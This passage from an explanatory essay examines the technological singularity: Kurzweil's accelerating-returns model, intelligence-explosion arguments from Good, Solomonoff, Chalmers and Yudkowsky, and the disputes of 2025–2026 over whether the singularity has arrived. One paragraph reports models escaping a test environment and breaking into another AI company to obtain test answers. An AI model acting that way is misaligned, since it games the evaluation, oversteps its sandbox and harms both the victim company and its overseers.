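Many AI researchers distanced themselves from the idea. Their professional association, the AAAI, convened a panel in 2008 and 2009 that was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". Sandberg reported that some critics wanted to drop the term, and that others dismissed the subject as physically impossible because they assumed it required a mathematical infinity.

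Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon began their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* by listing popular claims they were not making. They did not offer a detailed story of the future, or assume that Moore's law would continue, that faster computers would mean faster thought, or that technological trends were exponential rather than S-shaped. They also didn't assume that progress in AI would accelerate on the way to human-level machines, or that such machines would be conscious. They kept the claim that human-level AI might lead fairly rapidly to AI far beyond human level, in effect giving up the first of Yudkowsky's schools to defend the third.

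In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the institute's brand and its web address, singularity.org. In the same announcement Muehlhauser said the word's meaning had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute began investigating self-improving AI.

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, the following month. MIRI (2013) said that it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, as the sale agreement required. Staff and supporters still had positive associations with the old name. Reputation did affect the choice of the new one, because researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

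The first large survey of researchers' views on the argument avoided the word as well. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), questioned authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. They described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. They then asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

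| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half thought the argument was unlikely to be right, and fewer than a third thought it likely. When Grace's team surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, a majority gave it about an even chance or better. Both surveys asked what would happen if AI did nearly all the research, not whether or when it would. They also predate the AI systems that brought the word back into use.

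### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, revived the word in June 2025 with his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Altman then makes the kind of forecast that a real prediction horizon would rule out. He writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become abundant and whole classes of jobs disappear.

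His singularity is mainly accelerating change, "one smooth curve" on which each wonder soon becomes routine. He also describes AI tools helping researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes from an AI rewriting its own code unaided. He expects a similar loop in industry once robots can build other robots and the factories that supply them.

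Altman observes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, interviewed in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact: feeling that we have reached a critical moment is no evidence that we have. If a quantity doubles every year, each year's gain roughly equals all the earlier gains combined, whether it is the tenth year or the fiftieth.

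In a podcast released on July 25, 2026, Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch, though not very seriously. He did not define the term in the remarks the press quoted. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the threshold as the point where technology can improve itself, but that was the reporter's wording. Quiroz-Gutierrez connects the lunch conversations with superintelligent AI, so Altman may have meant that such AI has emerged.

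Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, had been saying the same thing since January. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), he repeated in late July that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "we are in the Singularity". Of the word's competing meanings, his use is closest to the emergence of superintelligence, although superintelligence usually means more than being superhuman at many things.

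Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, saying in May 2026 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase implies that the singularity is approaching rather than already here, but it doesn't make clear which meaning of the word he intended. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* adds that Hassabis described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which refers only to acceleration.

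Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, did define the word. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up. On October 17, 2026, in a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon", he told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun.

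Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 paper, but he used "singularity" to mean accelerating change caused by AI. He started from research productivity, which has fallen for half a century in most countries even as the number of researchers has grown. He thought AI could reverse this decline, citing mathematical problems it had helped solve, drugs it had largely designed, and laboratory equipment it could operate. These examples show AI contributing to discoveries in several fields, but they don't measure whether science as a whole has sped up.

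Clark's own company, Anthropic, did not think that the intelligence explosion had fully arrived. Its *When AI builds itself*, published some months before the lecture, describes recursive self-improvement as an AI fully designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet". This is compatible with Clark's position only because his definition requires less.

Journalists used the word even more broadly. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected opinions for a package called "Welcome to the Singularity". The opinions covered three questions that would matter even if AI stopped improving: whether AI can be morally good, whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will become conscious.

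### The replies

Most of the experts who answered Altman in the summer of 2026 disagreed with him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied, "No, and nor does Altman" (TechCentral, 2026). He cited Altman's own timetable, in which AI would be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good reply if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one if it means the gentle singularity, in which people may still do most of the research for years.

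Roman Yampolskiy objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Under the accelerating-change meaning, sufficiently rapid progress is the singularity, so his objection depends on a definition that Altman may not share. The University of Sydney also published a reply, claiming that the term has "a precise meaning", due to Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds ours and repeatedly improves itself. But two of the four routes in Vinge's paper relied on improved human minds.

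In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing different at the time. If the comparison holds, Altman could be right without being able to know it, and the fact that daily life still feels ordinary doesn't count against him. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He said current systems do not keep learning from experience, so working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

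Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he therefore tries several definitions and concludes that none has been met. He argues that people can still switch the machines off, that people and machines have not merged, and that the future is no harder to foresee than before. For Good's meaning, he uses ten tasks from a bet about whether AI can match the best humans, and counts at most two that AI can do.

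That count is the most concrete part of his case, but also the part most likely to go out of date. The list includes Nobel-calibre discoveries as well as Oscar-calibre screenplays, and Clark said in his October lecture that people had used AI to propose solutions to problems including Navier–Stokes, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Marcus also argues that companies would not be rehiring staff if the singularity had come. Rehiring is evidence about how useful current AI is to employers, which could lag well behind what happens inside AI laboratories.

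Some of the dispute was about losing control of AI, which Kurzweil had expected but which is not among Sandberg's nine meanings. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to the test. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman and took the break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a score that people told them to maximise, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Such an escape may be a serious danger, but it doesn't make the next generation of AI better.

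Even people who agree on a definition can disagree about whether the singularity has arrived. TechCentral put the question to two South African experts, the investment adviser Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, and both chose recursive self-improvement as the test. Sidley thought it had started, because he expected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to design and write its own next version with people playing only a peripheral role. Rosman would not say that the singularity had arrived. He pointed out that AI companies will at first hold much of the relevant evidence, so everyone else will depend partly on what those companies choose to disclose.

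## The view that evolution accelerates itself and machines continue it

Kurzweil regards the singularity as a late stage of evolution. He thinks evolution has been speeding up since life began, because each stage produces better methods for the next to use, and that self-improving machines will continue the process. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

### Each stage supplies the tools for the next

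In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored: atoms, DNA, brains, technology, a merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally a universe full of intelligent matter. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. Each epoch makes the next possible. DNA gave evolution a reliable record of what had worked. Evolution then produced brains that could try out ideas by imagining them, and those brains, with the help of thumbs, produced technology.

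The same thing happens on a smaller scale within each epoch. Animal body plans settled during the Cambrian explosion, roughly half a billion years ago, and later evolution could modify organs such as the brain without starting over. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but engineers now use computers to work out many of the details.

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil says that what grows is "order", by which he means information that fits a purpose. An organism's purpose is to survive, and a stock-trading program's is to make money. Under this definition, a simpler design can count as progress. But the definition provides no common unit for comparing a trilobite with a trading program, so nobody can directly check that order has grown exponentially from one to the other.

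Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, and as it nears its limit, people invest more in finding a replacement. On this view, long-run exponential growth is a series of S-curves. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until smaller ones could no longer hold a vacuum. By then, transistors were already established in portable radios.

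He estimates that the rate of such shifts doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. That total is a little high. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 20,460 years, but smooth acceleration gives about 15,000.

### A model of the feedback

The appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the argument into equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

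V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is the growth equation dX/dt = gX^φ with φ equal to 1, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If c₁c₂ is 0.23 per year, they double every three years.

Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, which he takes to grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

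The solution, with k standing for c₁c₂c₃, is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(k/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

Suppose knowledge starts by doubling every three years and resources double every twenty. After twenty years the doubling time for knowledge has fallen to a year and a half, and after forty years to nine months. This is runaway growth, but W is finite at every date. Kurzweil also gets a double exponential from the value of networks, using the same equation as Sandberg's variant with a logarithm.

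He rejected a φ above 1, which would make knowledge infinite, because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the trends fitted a double exponential. So although he is the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, he doesn't predict a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The model assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Because c₂ is constant, a unit of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as at the start. If each new piece of knowledge took computing power in proportion to the square root of W, φ would be 0.5 and each doubling would take longer than the last. Kurzweil thinks his assumption is conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, but improvements that each multiply performance can still become harder to find.

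The second exponential comes from Kurzweil's assumption that N, the spending on computing, grows exponentially. He bases this on history. As computers became more cost-effective, people spent more on improving them, and a handful of projects in the 1940s grew into an industry with revenues of over a trillion dollars a year. Spending on computing can grow faster than the economy for decades, but not indefinitely.

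### Forty-nine machines

The best evidence for the law is a chart in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It plots how many instructions per second 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century provided per $1,000, in constant dollars. The machines span five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was faster than exponential. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year around 2000.

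The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought a device from 1901 could compete with those of 2001. This is a good answer, because speed and price are measurable and the improvement is so large that it would show up whichever machines he chose.

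The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis was more worried about the upward bend. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he points out that Kurzweil finds double exponentials only when he divides by price. The chart combines a rise in performance with a fall in cost. If both follow S-curves, their ratio may bend upwards for a while and then stop.

Later hardware allows a rough test of Kurzweil's fitted formula, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and 5,000 trillion in 2022. In late 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card, for $1,599, or a little over $900 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion calculations per second at standard precision, about one-sixtieth of the formula's figure for 2022. At 8-bit precision, which is often enough for neural networks, it performs about 660 trillion, roughly an eighth of that figure.

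Even the generous count gives one doubling every 1.2 years since 2000, the same pace the formula gives for the year 2000. Exponential growth continued, through changes in chip design that fit Kurzweil's account well, but the doublings stopped getting faster. His model differs from ordinary exponential growth because it predicts that they keep getting faster.

### S-curves and their ceilings

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. On a logistic S-curve, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains. At first the amount remaining barely changes, so the curve looks exponential. Modis calculates that the exponential does not rise 15 per cent above the S-curve until the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, so anyone looking at earlier data could easily mistake one for the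 other.

Kurzweil replies that paradigms form a chain, in which a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens. Modis answers that such chains flatten too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but in each case the waves together made one large S-curve. Kurzweil doesn't really dispute this, but he and Modis disagree about how high the ceiling is. Kurzweil expects growth to end when intelligence has put the available matter and energy to use, which he places beyond this century.

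To estimate the ceiling, Modis starts from Kurzweil's remark that technology is nearing the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. In cases such as American oil production and world population, Modis places the knee at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling. Technology could then grow about fourteenfold at most. But Modis also points out that an exponential has no knee, and that the apparent bend moves with the scale of the vertical axis. Any ceiling calculated from the knee's position is therefore arbitrary too.

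Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off while it is still under way. One S-curve, fitted to the twentieth century, has world population levelling off at 9 billion. Another, fitted to two thousand years of data, levels off at 1.75 trillion, though he gives that figure a very wide margin of error. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about thirty times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for a time at 33 per cent of the population. By 2023 two-thirds of the world's population was online.

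### The milestone charts

Kurzweil extends the law back before computers with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. Complex cells appeared about two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line.

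The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events, because the biological ones, such as the appearance of mammals and primates, are steps on the way to human beings. Someone could pick similar branching points in the ancestry of cows, which would have kept pace with ours for the first few billion years of the chart, but nobody would conclude from this that evolution had been accelerating towards cows.

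To answer the charge that he had chosen his events selectively, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. But Modis, who had collected those lists, says that only twelve were independent. Of the other three, one consisted of Modis's own guesses, one had reached him without dates, which he supplied, and one was an average of thirteen of the other lists.

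Even fifteen fully independent lists would share a bias, because people living today wrote all of them. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives a short proof that this bias could be enough to produce the line on Kurzweil's chart. Suppose a historian wants to cover a very long period but also include recent events, and so picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and so on. The gaps are 90, 900 and 9,000 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the points fall on a perfectly straight line, and the apparent acceleration comes from how the historian chose the events.

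Modis came to suspect something similar about his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann found the opposite trend. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he argues that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more important changes than he had, including electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrialised countries. His list is as selective as Kurzweil's, which suggests that the trend depends on which events are chosen.

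The journalist Kevin Drum raised a different objection, about where the line leads. He noticed that it stopped about thirty years before the book came out, so in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) he extended it to the present. He found that inventions on the scale of the computer should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), arguing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity that year. Kelly also argued that a plain exponential looks vertical at whatever date the graph ends.

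Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that forecasters may extend a straight line on a linear time axis but not on a logarithmic one. He meant the chart only to show past acceleration. He replied to Kelly's point about exponentials by arguing that the level the curve has reached is what matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, although it has the same shape on a graph.

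The second reply is right. A machine that can do an engineer's job matters because of what it can do, whatever the shape of the curve that led to it. Kurzweil seems not to have noticed how much he concedes in the first reply. On the chart, each interval is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present, so the events follow the same pattern as von Foerster's population curve, with the present in place of his doomsday date. This pattern isn't exponential growth, and it can't be evidence for a model in which growth always stays finite.

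Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to a merged set of 28 milestones. The exponential, in which change grows by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018. It also predicted one every six days from 2022, with infinite change within a year, which didn't happen. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033.

### Closed and open evolution

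In 2000 Kurzweil debated Gunther Stent, the biologist who had predicted the end of progress. In the transcript, *Information Technology Symposium* (*Partisan Review*, 2000), Kurzweil distinguishes closed from open evolution. Evolution simulated in a computer is closed because people have fixed its parameters, the size of the machine and the amount of data. It contains only a limited amount of what he calls chaos, the disorder from which evolution draws new options, so it accelerates and then levels off. Such a system may predict the stock market well enough to make some money, but it will not keep improving. Evolution on Earth is relatively open, and he says a civilisation of humans and machines could draw on the disorder of the whole universe.

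By this reasoning, a program that evolves inside an isolated computer against a fixed test will not bring about a singularity, however fast it runs. Yet five years later Kurzweil expected machines to rewrite their own source code and increase their abilities without limit. These views are consistent if the machines keep drawing on the outside world, for example through experiments and new problems that people want solved.

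A shortage of chaos probably doesn't explain the levelling off, though, since a computer can generate as much randomness as anyone likes. In the OneMax example, no amount of random flipping can raise the score of an eight-digit string above 8, because that is the highest score the task allows. Kurzweil comes closer to this explanation elsewhere, when he writes that the key to any evolutionary process is defining the problem. In nature the problem keeps changing, as when wolves become faster and deer have to escape them. Experiments are needed to find out whether software can keep generating new problems for itself in this way.

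### Whether "evolution" names one mechanism

Kurzweil's law covers biology and technology only if the same cause speeds up both. At the level of Lewontin's three principles they do look alike:

| | Biology | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and changing environments | Human ingenuity and changing markets |
| Inheritance | DNA | Drawings, books and computer files |
| Selection | Survival and reproduction | Engineers' tests and customers' choices |

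Lewontin's principles don't imply acceleration, and the part of Kurzweil's model that does fits technology far better than biology. The equation dW/dt = c₂V means that better computers help engineers design the next computers, whereas a wolf's longer legs have no such influence on the next mutation. A few biological inventions, such as DNA and flexible body plans, may have made later evolution more productive, but they were rare, and whether adaptation as a whole has accelerated has to be judged from measured rates. The second exponential has even less of a parallel in biology, because it relies on investors who expect a return.

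Kurzweil writes that the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computers double their capacity every year. Only the computers' growth is exponential in this comparison, so it makes more sense to say that biological evolution produced a new and faster process than that both follow a single law. Kurzweil could accept this and keep most of his forecasts, but he could no longer use billions of years of evolution as evidence for them.

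### The forecasts so far

Kurzweil gave dates, which many writers on the singularity avoid.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers match the brain's 10^16 calculations per second | 2010 | Japan's K computer reached this in 2011 |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Chips were still gaining transistors in the 2020s |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2023 | About 15 times short, counting 8-bit calculations |
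| Scientists understand in detail how every brain region works | About 2025 | They don't |
| A machine passes for human in conversation | By the end of 2029 | Achieved in short tests |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap raw materials | The 2020s | Nothing close to this exists |

The forecast about conversation once seemed the most reckless. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the timetable highly unrealistic, and that Kurzweil had bet $20,000 on it against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires much longer interviews and is still open, but Kurzweil looks far more likely to win than he did when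 he made it.

He was less accurate about how it would happen. He thought the most promising route was to copy the design of the human brain, which microscopic robots would scan from inside by 2030. GPT-4.5 instead learned mainly from text. He had mentioned training neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, but as one option among several.

This weakens the link between Kurzweil's hardware dates and his dates for intelligence. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) accepts Moore's law but questions the labels on Kurzweil's chart that equate amounts of computing with the brains of various animals. Kurzweil's figures for the human brain range from 10^16 calculations per second, enough to reproduce what its regions do, to 10^19 for a detailed simulation of every neuron. He thought such differences hardly mattered, since on his curve a thousandfold error delays the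 date by only about eight years. But if nobody has to simulate a brain, we can't use either figure to predict when machines will match one.

Kurzweil's predictions were least accurate where progress depends on living bodies or physical manufacturing. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years, since researchers had already done it in mice by blocking a gene. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, but it works mainly by reducing appetite. Patients in one of the main trials took the drug for 68 weeks, a period that faster computers would not have shortened.

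## The view that machines designing machines outrun evolution

Kurzweil treats self-improving machines as the latest stage of evolution, but most writers who expect an intelligence explosion treat them as a break with it. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps whatever happens to work, whereas a designer can understand a machine and plan a better one. These writers expect runaway growth because each improvement produces a better designer. They use evolution mainly for comparison, arguing that if a slow and blind process could produce human minds, intelligent designers ought to go further and faster.

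### Good's argument step by step

Good put the argument into three sentences, which contain five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
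5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows from the first two if "better" means better than people could design, but an explosion requires each machine to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose people have built the best machine they can. Because it is better at design than people are, it can design a machine better than any that people could design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

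If each machine designs a better one, the improvements never end, but they might shrink. If the second machine is one unit of ability ahead of the first, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine in the series will ever be two units ahead of the first. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the size of the gains.

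None of the five steps involves selection. Good thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to build the first ultraintelligent machine.

### Trials in the world and trials in the head

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because "the world acts as its own simulator". Wolves with longer legs, for example, have to live, hunt and breed before selection can favour the trait. People can ask "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such simulations much faster still, and Vinge expected the result to be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

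Having machines design machines mostly changes where the trials take place. An engineer who imagines ten bridges and rejects nine is still varying and selecting, and Vinge described software development in much the same way at the 1993 symposium. Discarding bad designs before anyone builds them saves time. How much it saves depends on how well the simulation matches the world, since an engineer with a wrong theory of wind may reject the right bridge. Correcting the theory takes experiments, and many of them can run only as fast as the physical processes they test.

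### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, was early in putting the loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines of equal ability together. At the start c is 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, also 1 at the start, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

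dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that money adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates. This gives the growth equation with φ equal to 2, as in von Foerster's population curve, so c becomes infinite at a definite date. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. This takes about eleven years when R is 0.1, and about twenty-one and a half when R is 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller delays it by only seventeen years.

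Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that point corresponds to an R of 0.1 and puts what he called the "infinity point" around 2036. The calculation assumes that someone has found the software for human-level AI by then, which he treated separately and considered much less certain.

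Like von Foerster, he didn't believe in the infinity. He thought the doubtful assumption in his equations was that the cost of computing would keep falling. For undiscovered technologies, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, and the equations support this less than he suggests. With R at 0.1, c takes more than five years to double and reaches about 12 after ten years. It passes 100 only about six weeks before the infinity, which is where he expected the equations to fail.

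The artificial researchers in the model become cheaper and more numerous but no more intelligent. Chalmers calls this kind of argument a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, though the two can occur together. Suppose each machine takes two years of subjective time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first step takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physical limits would prevent this, but Chalmers sees no reason to think human brains are close to those limits.

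### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose premises people can dispute one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
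2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building the next machine, or a successful effort to stop it. Chalmers thought unwillingness or deliberate prevention was the most likely reason the singularity might not happen.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible. If people evolved a human-level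 AI, they could probably improve the evolutionary algorithm soon afterwards and run it for longer. In a talk that The New Atlantis reported, Chalmers named simulated evolution as the most plausible route to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

Chalmers is therefore a partial exception among these writers, because he allows that selection might play a large part in reaching AI+, though he doesn't base the explosion on it. He notes that evolution could count as a case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he means creation in a more direct sense. He also argues that designers can practise "hill-leaping", seeing a promising region of the fitness landscape some distance away and going straight to it instead of having to climb the nearest hill.

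The third premise contains the assumption that Good left out, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type.

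He defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was fairly small, he says, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can decide whether a breakthrough happens. But it's weak evidence about a long series of machines, because the comparison doesn't measure how much easier a computer makes the next breakthrough.

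The argument also works without a single scale of intelligence. It requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of it. Programming ability would then grow explosively, and other abilities would grow to the extent that they correlate with it. A machine could become extraordinarily good at writing programs without getting much better at making peace, and Chalmers leaves open how strong the correlations are.

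### The evidence from hominid brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a measure of how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next in the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky thinks better organisation accounts for most of the difference in ability. In his view, the evolutionary process stayed roughly the same throughout, with no new invention comparable to sexual reproduction, so the record can indicate how hard it was for a constant process to keep improving minds.

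His main observation is that successive improvements in hominids didn't get much harder to evolve. The step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. If each improvement had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second step should have taken far longer. Other species should also have nearly caught up while hominids struggled for small gains, just as many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

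His second argument is about brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a more efficient brain could have done the same thinking with less tissue. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, selection would have favoured smaller brains, leaving more energy for other uses. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that better organisation made additional brain tissue more valuable.

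One objection is that selection on brains may have become much stronger as hominids came to compete more with their wits than with their teeth, which could have masked diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results about a mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage s in a population of N. Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of half a million, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. For an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefits of better brains had shrunk like this, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

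But the formulas concern reproductive advantage, which need not correspond to the ability to solve problems. If hominids preferred to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny mental advantage could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the inference from hominids to machines, since an AI trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly cleverer than its neighbour.

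His next step is to put the product in charge of the process. Natural selection improved minds from outside, at a pace that didn't depend on how good they were. A self-improving AI would supply the effort itself, so the better it became, the faster it would move along the same curve. A simple model shows what that implies. Let X be ability and W the total amount of selection or design work that has gone into it, with X = W^p. If the machine does the work at a rate proportional to its ability, dW/dt = X, and therefore

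dX/dt = pX^(2 − 1/p)

This is the growth equation again, with φ = 2 − 1/p.

| p | Under steady outside selection | When the machine does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gains get smaller and smaller | Growth is linear |
| 1 | Gains are steady | Growth is exponential |
| 2 | Gains get larger and larger | X becomes infinite in finite time |

Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as linear or moderately better than linear. He adds that stronger selection on brains could explain all of the upward bend. In that case p is 1, and the record supports exponential but not runaway growth. To infer runaway growth from the record, one has to assume that design ability rises faster than in proportion to X.

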